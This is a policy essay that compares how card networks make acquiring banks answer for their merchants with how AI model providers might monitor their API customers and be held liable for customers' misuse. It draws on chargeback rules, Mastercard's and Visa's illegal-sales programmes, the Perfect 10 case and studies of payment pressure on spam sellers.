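# Should AI Model Providers Answer for Their Customers' Misuse? Lessons from Card Network Merchant Monitoring

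## Who is involved in a card payment and in a call to an AI model

Card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, set the rules under which banks exchange card payments. Banks sign up the shops, and the networks' rules require each bank to check its shops, keep monitoring them, and cover certain losses when a shop cannot pay. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement gatekeeper liability because it places responsibility on a firm that could stop another party's wrongdoing by refusing service.

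Companies that run AI models have a similar problem. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another firm's software send requests and receive answers. The buyer may use that access to build a homework helper or to commit fraud. This raises the questions of how closely the provider should watch its customers and who should pay when one does harm. Card networks have dealt with both questions since the 1990s. Their record is useful only so far as the two businesses are alike, which depends on the roles of the parties in each.

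### One card purchase

Suppose someone buys an $80 pair of shoes from a small online shop. The buyer is the cardholder, the bank that provided the card is the issuing bank, or issuer, and the shop is the merchant. The acquirer is the bank that gives the merchant access to the card network and answers to the network for that merchant. Many small shops don't deal with an acquirer directly but sign up with a payment facilitator, a firm that enrols many merchants under its own arrangement with an acquirer.

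When the buyer enters a card number, the details travel from the shop through the facilitator to the acquirer, and then across the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same route. The acquirer later sends the issuer the final record of the sale, a stage called clearing. The 2007 *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, explains that by this point only financial liability has shifted, not money. The money moves at settlement, from the issuer through the network to the acquirer and on to the shop, which typically receives its $80, less fees, within a few days. The issuer then bills the buyer.

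### How a chargeback moves the loss

Suppose the shoes never arrive. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook for examiners at the OCC, another US bank regulator, describes the process for credit card purchases. The buyer must first try to settle the matter with the shop. If that fails, the buyer has 60 days from receiving the card statement to tell the issuer, though a network may allow longer. The issuer puts a temporary credit on the account and asks for the shop's paperwork. If it upholds the complaint, it starts a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. The acquirer returns $80 to the issuer and takes the same amount from the shop, in this case through the facilitator.

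Under Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*, an acquirer with a good answer to a dispute can make a "second presentment", which takes the money back from the issuer. The issuer can then take the case to arbitration, where Mastercard decides which side bears the loss, so nobody has to go to court. Visa counted 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Many disputes don't involve crime. The OCC lists expired authorisations, double billing and missing refunds among the common causes, alongside undelivered goods and stolen cards.

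If the shop cannot pay because it has gone bankrupt or its owner has vanished, the acquirer still owes the issuer the money. The OCC says this exposure can last up to 180 days, so a shop that takes $10,000 a day could leave its acquirer with as much as $1.8 million of past sales still open to dispute. Acquirers earn little on each sale, and a bad merchant can do them serious damage. National State Bank in Metropolis, Illinois, closed in December 2000 after losses that the FDIC found were partly due to poor control of its merchant business. The FDIC compares an acquirer to a lender because it relies on the merchant's ability to pay later and protects itself by choosing merchants carefully and monitoring them afterwards.

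A payment facilitator makes the chain longer, but the acquirer stays responsible. In its rulebook of June 2026, Mastercard (2026) holds the acquirer responsible for "all acts and omissions" of a facilitator and of every merchant under it, with some modifications for the United States. Other rules keep the extra link in view:

- A facilitator may not serve another facilitator, so nobody can stack one on top of the next.
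- Payment messages carry one ID for the facilitator and another for the individual shop.
- The facilitator must hand over its vetting records as soon as the acquirer asks for them.
- A shop with more than $10 million a year in Mastercard and Maestro sales must sign with an acquirer directly, unless its trade is exempt or the acquirer supervises the facilitator more closely. Closer supervision includes read-only access to the facilitator's systems and a monthly review of at least 5% of its newly enrolled shops.

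### One request to a model

When a student types a question into a tutoring app, the student is the end user and the company behind the app is the API customer. The company's software adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to a model provider under the company's account. The provider checks the account, runs the model, returns an answer and adds the request to the company's bill. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) described the same basic chain when the typical product was face recognition or translation.

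A provider could record a request's metadata, such as its time, network address and size, as well as what the customer sends and what the model returns. It can also keep data it generates while handling the request, and use all of these records to build profiles of normal use. Providers already record some of this data because they charge by usage. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and those logs may include prompts and responses.

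The provider sees the student's question but may know nothing about the student unless the tutoring company, which holds the account, passes something on. OpenAI recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same for each person. OpenAI can then act against one abuser without shutting down the whole app. *Safety checks* describes cutting off a single identifier completely when OpenAI is highly confident of a violation. The identifier is optional, whereas Mastercard requires its equivalent, the ID of the individual shop behind a facilitator.

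Often another firm stands between the API customer and the provider, such as a gateway, which routes requests to several providers, or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models. Resellers that forward requests through accounts in other names are a less welcome kind of intermediary. On Bedrock, the rules on who can read customers' content changed during 2026. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they let Amazon send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would hold them for 30 days and allow human review. With earlier models, the content had stayed inside AWS. AWS now classes that sharing arrangement as a legacy setting and does not support review by providers.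 If a provider requires human review as a condition of access, AWS does the reviewing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, retained content also stays with AWS and does not go to the provider.

### Where the roles match

| Function | Card payment | Call to a model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who uses the service | Cardholder | End user | Loose: a cardholder is often the one with the complaint, while an end user may be the wrongdoer |
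| Business that serves that person | Merchant | API customer | Close |
| Firm that brings in many small businesses | Payment facilitator | Gateway or cloud platform | Partial: the duties vary by contract |
| Firm that admits a business and can cut it off | Acquirer | Model provider, or the cloud platform | Disputed |
| Author of the rules | Card network | Model provider | Disputed: each provider writes rules for its own models only |
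| Firm that takes up the complaint | Issuing bank | None | No counterpart |

People disagree about whether an AI model provider is more like a card network or an acquirer. A provider writes the usage policy, as a network writes its rulebook, but it also opens and closes accounts, as an acquirer does. The comparison affects who people think should pay for misuse, because under card rules the acquirer covers a merchant's unpaid chargebacks, while the network decides disputes between the banks. Someone who sees OpenAI as an acquirer will expect it to pay, while someone who sees it as a network will look to a firm further down the chain.

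The comparison with card payments depends on how the customer buys access. On Bedrock, the split of roles resembles the card system fairly well, since a provider can set human review as a condition and AWS carries it out. A provider that sells directly does both jobs, so it may be closer to American Express, which the OCC describes as running a three-party network, with issuer and acquirer in one firm. But American Express has a contract with the cardholder as well as the shop, whereas a provider may have no relationship with the end user of a customer's app. A model provider also supplies part of the product, because its model generates the phishing email or fake photograph, while card networks and acquirers don't make the goods. That is an argument for asking more of providers than of acquirers, though the history of card networks can't settle whether it is right.

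### Four differences that could break the comparison

**Providers can often read the requests their customers send, while acquirers see mainly the amounts and parties in a payment.** The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, lists warning signs for acquirers in its *Wolfsberg AML Guidance on Credit/Charge Card Issuing and Merchant Acquiring Activities* (2009). Most concern sales volumes, refund and chargeback rates, and the identity of the owners. An acquirer can also visit a shop or study what the shop claims to sell, but it does not see what goes into each parcel. A provider can read each request unless the customer's terms rule out keeping it (zero data retention) or a cloud platform holds the record.

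This advantage is smaller than it sounds. Javadi and colleagues note that the same object-recognition service might help one customer run a warehouse and another run video surveillance, and that usage patterns will often only hint at misuse. When a merchant cheats buyers, the acquirer receives their complaints through a standard channel, with the disputed sum attached. The provider has no such channel, and may read a request without ever learning what came of it.

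**Victims of AI misuse are usually outside the transaction.** *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists harms including fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The person in a fake image has bought nothing from the app or the provider, so there is no payment for a card issuer to reverse. Mastercard also caps the total charged back at the amount of the original transaction. That cap makes sense for a purchase such as a pair of shoes, but the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack bears no relation to the price of the model requests used in it.

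Card payments can also harm people outside the transaction, such as the owner of a counterfeited handbag brand. The brand owner cannot file a chargeback, and a buyer who knowingly bought the counterfeit and likes it will not. Mastercard covers such cases with a separate rule against illegal or brand-damaging transactions. The record of such rules is probably a better guide for AI than the record of chargebacks.

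**No single network links all AI model providers.** Mastercard can bar a merchant from accepting its cards through any acquirer, but OpenAI can only close a customer's account with OpenAI. The customer can then apply to Anthropic or Google, and no shared rule requires either company to refuse. A strict provider therefore risks losing honest customers to a lenient one, while dishonest customers just switch providers. Acquirers compete for merchants too, but all of them must follow the network's rules.

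**People can avoid every provider by using freely downloadable models.** Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, and no provider can close their account or inspect their logs. Williams and colleagues, who consider only firms that modify models and not those that use them unchanged, warn that releasing weights may increase the risk from later modifications, including ones that remove safety features. A fraudster can switch to a downloaded model without anyone's agreement, whereas a shop that loses its card account needs its buyers to agree to pay in cash or cryptocurrency. How much this weakens control over providers depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best paid ones at the wrongdoer's particular task.

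### How much to see, and how much to pay for

Visibility and liability are separate questions. Visibility concerns how much a provider should be able to observe, including the content of requests, the identity of its customers, and the people behind those customers. Liability concerns how much the provider should pay when something goes wrong. People tend to argue about the two together, but a legislator could require extensive monitoring without compensation, or compensation without any particular kind of monitoring.

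An acquirer owes the issuer for a bankrupt merchant's chargebacks even if it noticed nothing odd, so it has a financial reason to monitor merchants. Mastercard also gives acquirers ways to do this, such as the right to see a payment facilitator's vetting records. If a law made Anthropic pay for misuse by Bedrock customers while only AWS held the content of their calls, Anthropic would have an acquirer's liability without that kind of access.

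Laws that base liability on what a provider knows can instead discourage monitoring. Javadi and colleagues examined the EU rules in force in 2020, which protected a passive host of other people's material until it actually knew of something illegal. They doubted that AI providers could claim this protection. If they could, they might lose it by actively monitoring, and they would have to act quickly on anything illegal they found. A provider might therefore prefer to "play dumb". Monitoring also raised a privacy problem, since requests can contain sensitive facts about people who never agreed to let the provider inspect their data, and the provider could hardly find those people to ask for consent without first reading it.

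The liability rule therefore partly determines how closely a provider monitors its customers. A provider that is liable only for misuse it knew about has a reason not to look for it, while one that is liable whether or not it knew has a reason to look hard and to turn away any customer who seems risky, including many who have done nothing wrong.

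## How banks came to answer for their merchants, 1990s to 2011

In the mid-1990s, lawyers disagreed about whether governments could control what people did on the internet. Some argued that the internet had no borders and was beyond the reach of local law. Others replied that governments could work through the companies people relied on to use it, including payment companies, because those companies had operations in particular countries. *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (MacCarthy, 2010) found that governments had mostly taken the second view. MacCarthy had been Visa's senior vice president for public policy, so the article is well informed and also sympathetic to the card networks.

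Visa and Mastercard made banks responsible for their merchants through private contracts, without waiting for legislators to act. Those contracts went further than US courts were willing to go.

### How a fine reaches the merchant

Visa has no contract with an ordinary shop, but it dictates part of the shop's contract with its acquirer. Visa (2023) requires every merchant agreement to forbid the merchant from submitting a transaction that it knows, or should have known, is illegal, and to let Visa limit or end the merchant's access. The ban on illegal transactions dates back to at least 2008, when, as MacCarthy notes, both networks' rulebooks forbade acquirers from accepting them and Visa's set penalties for acquirers whose merchants made illegal sales across borders.

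Fines follow the same chain of contracts. Suppose a website sells fake medicines through a payment facilitator, and Mastercard fines the acquirer $200,000. The acquirer bills the facilitator, which bills the website. If the website has $5,000 left in its account and its owner has disappeared, the facilitator is $195,000 short. If the facilitator then fails, the acquirer bears the rest. LegitScript, which monitors merchants for acquirers, describes the fines as passing down to acquirers and to e-commerce platforms that process payments.

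Mastercard decides, without a lawsuit, whether someone broke the rules and how much the acquirer, the merchant's bank, owes. The acquirer, not the merchant, responds to the accusation. This arrangement is quick and cheap to run, but the merchant's defence depends on a bank that may find it easier to close the account than to contest the accusation.

### Checks before and after a merchant opens

The networks tell acquirers which checks to make on their merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires an acquirer to do the following before it accepts a merchant:

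- Identify the business and its principal owners, verify what they say, and screen them against sanctions lists.
- Confirm that the business operates legally in a country where the acquirer has a licence to serve it.
- Make sure that the merchant isn't trading under another company's name.
- Give the merchant the four-digit category code that best describes its line of business.
- Consult a shared list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped.

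The acquirer must keep its records for at least two years after the contract ends. These may include photographs of the premises and invoices showing that the merchant has a supplier. If Mastercard finds the screening inadequate, the acquirer has 30 days to fix it. After that, Mastercard can charge up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, to a maximum of $500,000 in any twelve months. An acquirer can owe these penalties for poor screening even if none of its merchants has harmed anyone.

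Banks were looking for much the same things in 2009, when the Wolfsberg Group told acquirers to be wary of owners who seemed not to understand their own business and of addresses that turned out to be mail drops.

A merchant's stated line of business is probably the most useful thing an acquirer collects, because the acquirer can compare it with everything the merchant does later. Mastercard requires acquirers to have daily reports or alerts on the money going to each merchant, and to compare the merchant's daily sales with an average over at least 90 days. A new merchant has no history, so the acquirer should compare its sales with its business plan and may also look at other merchants with the same category code. If a garden furniture shop suddenly takes hundreds of $9.99 payments, the acquirer has reason to ask why. The acquirer must also keep reviewing the merchant's website, and must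 repeat the original checks if the business changes hands, moves to another country or starts selling something else.

### Mastercard's and Visa's programmes against illegal sales

Mastercard's programme against illegal goods is called Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM). The rules it enforces forbid acquirers from taking part in or assisting anything illegal. They also forbid anything that, in Mastercard's opinion alone, damages its reputation or payment system, which can include lawful sales.

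A case may begin with the police, a trademark owner, an industry group, a cardholder's complaint or Mastercard's own searches. If Mastercard finds a violation, it notifies the acquirer, which normally has five business days to reply, or two if a government body started the case. The acquirer must hand over the merchant's application, contract and monthly sales figures. It must also explain what it has done to fix the problem and how the offending web address relates to the ones it approved.

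The fine can be $200,000 for each merchant involved. Mastercard can instead charge $2,500 a day, but only if the acquirer provides clear and convincing evidence that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. An acquirer whose records prove that a violation was ten days old would owe $25,000 instead of $200,000.

The starting fine is the same whether a shop sold ten fake handbags or ten thousand, though Mastercard may reduce it after looking at the sales volume. It may also reduce the fine if the acquirer stopped the sales within two business days of the notice or before Mastercard noticed them, or if the acquirer belongs to an optional scheme in which it hires an approved monitoring firm. LegitScript's *BRAM and VIRP Basics* puts the reduction for using such a firm at 75% to 100%. LegitScript sells this service, so it has an interest in the figure. If the figure is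 right, an acquirer that has monitored properly may pay little or nothing, even though the rule formally makes it pay for any violation.

Visa relies more heavily on permission in advance. Its Visa Integrity Risk Program replaced an earlier scheme, the Global Brand Protection Program, in 2023. It concentrates on trades that are legal but that Visa thinks could easily shelter illegal sales, and it sorts them into three tiers:

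| Tier | Harm that Visa associates with it | Examples, nearly all sold remotely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm to health, safety or wellbeing | Adult content, dating and escort services, gambling, pharmacies |
| 2 | Financial harm to individuals | Cryptocurrency exchanges, file-sharing lockers, games of skill |
| 3 | Breach of regulations, or deceptive marketing | Some trading platforms, telemarketing, subscriptions that continue unless the buyer cancels, cross-border tobacco sales |

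An acquirer needs Visa's approval before it takes on any of these merchants, and separate approval for each trade in the first tier, so a bank approved to serve adult sites needs further approval to add dating sites. The acquirer must also register nearly every such merchant with Visa and certify each year that the merchant has effective controls against illegal transactions. For adult sites, Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* also requires the merchant to let people report potentially illegal content and to resolve complaints within five business days. Unlike a chargeback, this process is open to people outside the transaction.

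Visa's guide does not list fines, and other sources differ on the amounts. G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* reports monthly fines of up to $100,000 for acquirers that fail to register, plus $2,000 for each unregistered merchant. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, puts the maximum fine at $400,000. It also reports that an acquirer pays $100,000 to register for the first two tiers and another $100,000 for each annual renewal. A bank that earned $2,000 a year from each high-risk merchant would need 50 of them to cover the renewal. A fee that high probably leaves these trades to a few specialist banks, regardless of how individual merchants behave.

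### What Congress added in 2006

Online gambling was the first big test of whether a government could use the card system to enforce its laws. Many US states banned it, but Americans could place bets on foreign websites that state officials could not reach, so officials turned to the banks. In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, pressed Citigroup and other institutions into blocking online gambling payments.

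MacCarthy describes in detail how the networks' existing system let banks follow their own countries' gambling laws. Each payment request carried the merchant's category code, which was 7995 for gambling, and requests for internet sales also carried a separate marker. A US bank could decline every request that had both the gambling code and the internet marker, while a British bank, whose customers could legally gamble online, could let those requests through.

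A casino could evade this method by giving itself the code of a T-shirt shop. To catch this, network staff placed test payments at popular gambling sites, followed each one through the system, and contacted the acquirer if the code was wrong. Then they tested the site again. The work was manual and had to continue, because merchants would have gone back to the false codes.

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which required payment systems to have policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to stop illegal online bets. The statute and its regulations gave card systems a safe harbour, a set of steps that counts as compliance, based closely on what the networks were already doing. A network that followed the steps for coding, blocking and testing transactions complied even if some illegal bets got through. Congress did not make banks pay for gamblers' losses,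 so their responsibility under the Act was much milder than an acquirer's duty to cover chargebacks.

Even so, the Act caused trouble, mostly because it never settled which bets were illegal. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury declined to define illegal gambling, saying that state laws differed too much. Federal law was also unclear on horse racing. A 1978 law appeared to allow betting across state lines if both states permitted it, but the Justice Department maintained that online bets on races were illegal, and banks had to decide which position to follow. Code 7995 did not help them, since it covered legal and illegal gambling alike. Because the regulators also protected banks that blocked legal bets by mistake, banks had good reason to block too much and little reason to be careful.

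MacCarthy concludes more generally that intermediaries are usually good at spotting a type of activity on their own systems but poor at judging whether it is legal. This seems right and probably applies to model providers too. OpenAI, for example, may be able to tell that a request concerns breaking into a computer network, but not whether the network's owner has given the customer permission to test it.

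The Act required less of internet companies than of banks. An attorney general could ask a court to order an internet service to remove a particular gambling site or link, but the order could not require the service to search for others. Since 1996, Congress had also protected internet companies from many claims over what their users posted. Card networks had no comparable protection.

### What the courts refused to add

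The networks' rules were private, so an outsider harmed by a merchant could not simply enforce them. Several sued instead. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeal court held that Visa had too little control over the advertising of merchants who marketed foreign lottery tickets to be liable for it.

The best-known attempt came from Perfect 10, which published photographs of models in a magazine and on a subscription website. It said that sites in several countries were selling pictures stolen from it, and it sent Visa, Mastercard and several payment firms repeated notices naming the sites. The companies admitted receiving some of the notices but did nothing, and Perfect 10 sued them in 2004. The trial judge dismissed the case before anyone had produced evidence, so the appeal judges had to assume that Perfect 10's factual claims were true and decide whether the companies would then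 have broken the law.

Two of the three judges ruled against Perfect 10. Smith (2007), in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Visa International Service Association*, wrote the majority opinion, which addressed two main copyright claims. The first was contributory infringement, which required Perfect 10 to show that the companies knew of the copying and either encouraged it or materially contributed to it. Smith held that they had done neither. Smith reasoned that the infringement consisted of copying, altering, displaying and distributing the pictures, and none of that took place on the payment networks. Card payments made infringement more profitable and so encouraged more of it, but without them a site could still steal pictures, give them away and earn money from advertising.

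The second claim, vicarious infringement, required a right and ability to supervise the wrongdoing and a direct financial interest in it. Perfect 10 pointed to the networks' own rules, which told banks to investigate illegal merchants and remove them. Smith accepted that losing card payments would frighten some sites into obeying, but held that "the mere ability to withdraw a financial carrot" was not control. Otherwise, software firms and electricity companies might also be liable, since the sites needed them. He also worried that a company could send bogus notices about a competitor, and that a network facing liability might stop serving any trade that looked legally risky.

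Judge Alex Kozinski dissented on almost every point. He argued that payment was part of the infringement, because copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to distribute copies by sale, and a sale needs a payment. "If cards don't process payment, pirates don't deliver booty," he wrote. He didn't think it mattered that pirates might find another way to get paid, since no earlier case had required a defendant to be able to stop the infringement completely. He rejected the comparison with electricity companies because they had no contractual right to cut off a customer for breaking the law, while the card networks had given themselves that right.

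Kozinski had the better argument about the networks' power. A site that sells pictures to strangers for small sums depends heavily on cards, and the majority was guessing when it said other payment methods would do. But Smith's fear of false notices was reasonable, and Kozinski answered it less fully. Perfect 10 itself had lost a merchant account in 2001 because too many customers disputed their charges, and it blamed hackers for the disputes.

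Payment firms were relieved by the ruling, which The Green Sheet's *Perfect storm of acquirer liability averted* (2007) described as reversing a trend towards holding them responsible for their merchants' conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, according to Quimbee's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Visa International Service Association*. But the protection had limits. Smith distinguished a California case in which a payment company had done much more than process cards for an illegal online lottery. Its representative had told the lottery's agent that the company had a "stronger stomach" than its rivals, and that court found that the company could be liable.

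The reasoning in *Perfect 10* helps AI companies less than the result does. Smith stressed repeatedly that no stolen picture passed through the defendants' computers. A model provider could not rely on that argument in the same form, because its own computers generate the harmful material. Later courts have considered the question directly for AI.

### Why make someone else pay?

Gatekeeper liability needs a justification because it makes one party pay for what another did. Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article on gatekeepers set out conditions that lawyers still use. They are that ordinary penalties fail to deter wrongdoers, that the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to turn them away, that its refusal would prevent the wrong, and that it can detect the wrong at a reasonable cost. An acquirer's refusal is more likely to prevent the wrong than a model provider's, because a refused merchant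 has fewer alternatives than a refused model customer.

Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley, in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability* (2005), focused less on fault. They argued that legislators should put the duty on whoever could stop the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", even if that was a payment company that had done nothing wrong. Offshore wrongdoers are hard to find, while a payment company has records of its merchants and can cut them off.

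MacCarthy objected that the cheapest way to stop a harm may still cost more than the harm itself, so a legislator needs to compare costs with benefits and not just one party's costs with another's. He added that enforcement costs more than people assume, as the manual testing of gambling sites showed. He also objected on grounds of fairness, because most people think it wrong to burden someone who had no real part in the offence, and he thought card networks were too remote from online gambling to deserve the blame for it. That judgement is open to doubt, given where he had worked and the fees that networks and banks earn on each sale.

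MacCarthy's most interesting objection is that if a company in the middle can prevent a harm cheaply, the victim could pay it to do so. Tiffany, the jeweller, wanted the auction site eBay to screen sellers for counterfeits, and the two negotiated for years without a deal. MacCarthy took this as a sign that the screening would have cost eBay more than it was worth to Tiffany. Tiffany may equally have hoped that a court would make eBay do the screening for free, and MacCarthy allowed that parties sometimes hold out for a change in the law. The argument also works only for victims who can negotiate beforehand, which someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image could not have done with the provider.

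### A merchant worth keeping that the bank drops

Assaf Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) identified a different problem in the case of internet service providers. A gatekeeper collects only a small part of the value its customers create. If it has to pay for all the harm they do, it will turn away customers whose activity does society more good than harm.

A hypothetical merchant earns its acquirer $2,000 a year and creates $50,000 of value for society as a whole. It also has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Society gains $40,000 a year by keeping the merchant, but an acquirer that must pay for all the harm expects to lose $8,000 a year, so it closes the account.

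It would close any account with a risk above 0.2%, the point at which the expected harm reaches $2,000. But keeping a merchant like this one benefits society up to a risk of 5%, so merchants with risks between 0.2% and 5% lose their accounts even though the value they create exceeds their expected harm. An acquirer with no liability makes the opposite mistake and keeps a merchant with a 10% risk, whose expected harm of $100,000 is twice the value it creates. The same arithmetic would apply to a model provider that earned $2,000 a year from a small software company.

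The acquirer would probably keep the merchant if it faced only BRAM's fixed $200,000 fine, which is far less than the $1 million of harm. Even if Mastercard caught every case, a 1% annual risk would cost the acquirer $2,000 a year on average, exactly what it earns from the merchant, and Mastercard surely misses some cases.

The acquirer could instead cover its expected loss by charging the merchant an extra $8,000 a year, which the merchant would pay if its profit were large enough. But much of the $50,000 may go to the merchant's customers, and a merchant that makes only $6,000 would have to close. The acquirer also has to know which merchants are risky. Suppose half its merchants have a risk of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%, and it can't tell them apart. It must charge each one for the average expected harm of $10,000, although a safe merchant's expected harm is only $1,000. Some of the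 safe merchants then leave, which raises the average risk of those that remain.

MacCarthy cites Douglas Lichtman and William Landes, who compared such liability to a tax on both lawful and unlawful activity. They thought the tax could still be worthwhile, for example if the unlawful activity did enough damage or was more sensitive to price than the lawful activity.

Insurance would protect the acquirer from a single ruinous year, but the acquirer would still pay the expected $10,000 through its premium. Insurance helps more if the insurer judges risk better than the acquirer does, or insists on precautions that reduce it.

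A negligence standard, under which the acquirer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, does more to close the gap. If proper checks cost $500 a year and halve the risk, the acquirer makes the checks, keeps the merchant and earns $1,500. Expected harm falls from $10,000 to $5,000, so after the $500 for checks, society's gain rises from $40,000 to $44,500. The victims bear the remaining $5,000 unless the merchant can pay. Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable care. For online gambling, regulators did so by adopting the networks' existing practice. Banks then knew what was required of them, but any new method would have to be shown to be at least as effective as the old one, and MacCarthy expected the 2006 system of codes and manual tests to continue indefinitely.

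## Whether payment pressure worked, and how merchants hid from it, 2011 to 2026

By 2011, card networks could fine acquirers for the merchants they served, but little public evidence showed whether the fines stopped anyone. Researchers could study this through email spam, because much of it advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software, and the sellers depended on card payments.

The four main studies of payment pressure between 2011 and 2018 are careful, but they don't independently confirm one another. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist, worked on all four, often with help from companies that wanted the pressure to succeed.

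### The banks behind the spam

Most spammers were advertisers working on commission. An "affiliate programme" ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and typically paid the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to work out which part of this business would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected about 969 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and traced those selling drugs, replicas and software to 45 affiliate programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer showed them which bank had received each payment. The 76 authorised payments went to just 13 banks. Three of those banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, served those behind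 more than 60%.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and rent hijacked computers cheaply, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. Even the quickest middlemen the researchers found needed at least five days, and they withheld some of the merchant's money in case of trouble. The researchers kept buying from the major programmes for four months after the study and found only one new bank.

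Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquirers would work quickly, partly because some of the sales may have been legal in the countries where those banks operated. They proposed that US issuers, the buyers' banks, refuse online payments to listed acquirers if the payments carried certain category codes, much as they already did for online gambling. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list, probably faster than a seller could find another bank. The plan relied on correct category codes. At the time, all the software purchases and 85% of the pharmacy purchases were coded correctly, perhaps because Visa fined acquirers heavily for wrong codes.

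The 95% figure measures spam rather than sales, so a programme that sold a lot with little spam would barely affect it. The researchers also assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions. A larger limitation was that they identified the banks as a bottleneck but did not observe what happened when someone put pressure on them.

### What happened when brand owners complained

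Brand owners' complaints soon tested whether payment pressure worked. Under agreements reached around 2011, a company whose products were being counterfeited could buy from a suspect site and send the evidence to a card network, which then identified the site's acquirer and told it to act or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also tightened its rules on online pharmacies and required acquirers taking on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

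In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 drug programmes and 15 counterfeit software programmes over about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and the payments went to 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints against the merchant accounts of more than 25 programmes. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that brand owners used the researchers' purchase data to complain to Visa.

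In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then examined their next purchase from the same programme and compared the results with those for accounts that programmes had stopped using for other reasons.

| Next test purchase | After 185 accounts without a complaint | After 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
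| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually drove a programme to another bank rather than out of business. The average also combines two trades with very different results. Of the 16 software accounts that had drawn complaints, 6 (38%) were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with 18% of those that had not. For drugs, the figures were 13% with a complaint and 18% without, so there was no sign that complaints put drug sellers out of business. These numbers are small, but they match what the sellers told each other at the time.

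Being forced to change banks or processors was still expensive for a merchant. Those that accepted high-risk merchants commonly withheld 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover chargebacks and fines, and a merchant that left under suspicion would probably lose that money. McCoy and colleagues put the loss at more than $1 million in many cases.

The software campaign went further because one large manufacturer complained about every programme it could find, and complained again whenever a programme opened a new account. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A user of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though two had survived by removing the manufacturer's products from their shops. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits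 of it, so the sellers' banks let them keep selling pirated copies of other companies' software.

The complaints probably don't account for the whole effect. Several software programmes used a Latvian bank that collapsed in the same month for unrelated reasons. The study also covered only Visa, and its purchases were irregular, with few between April and August 2011. Some orders may have failed because the seller recognised the buyer as a researcher.

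Drug sellers were richer and more numerous, and brand owners pursued them less thoroughly, but the sellers still felt the pressure. One affiliate wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm". The sellers' own countermeasures also lost them some sales. Fourteen drug programmes held orders until they had telephoned the buyer, and others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. An affiliate of a programme that demanded photo ID said only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programmes accepted orders only from existing customers, although an earlier study had found that repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales.

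Sellers also began to lie about what they sold. In 2010, almost 90% of the drug purchases carried the correct category code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high risk, almost half of the purchases over eight months carried a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries. In the last two of those months, the share was closer to 70%. This weakened the case for the 2011 proposal to block payments by code, which would have caught mainly the sellers who still used the correct codes.

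### PayPal and attacks for hire

For a few dollars a month, a "booter" service will flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. In 2014 most booters took payment through PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, watched 23 of them for about six weeks and then began reporting their accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated the accounts, froze the money in them, and searched for related accounts itself.

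The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. The booters were unable to take PayPal payments about 20% of the time before the reports began and 63% of the time afterwards. Seven of the 23 booters shut down. A notice on one defunct site blamed PayPal for forcing its owners to pay for servers with their own money.

The researchers had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, though this is less likely because the study chose booters with a fairly stable record of taking payments. The researchers did not measure whether attacks fell, and an attacker whose usual booter had closed could have moved to another.

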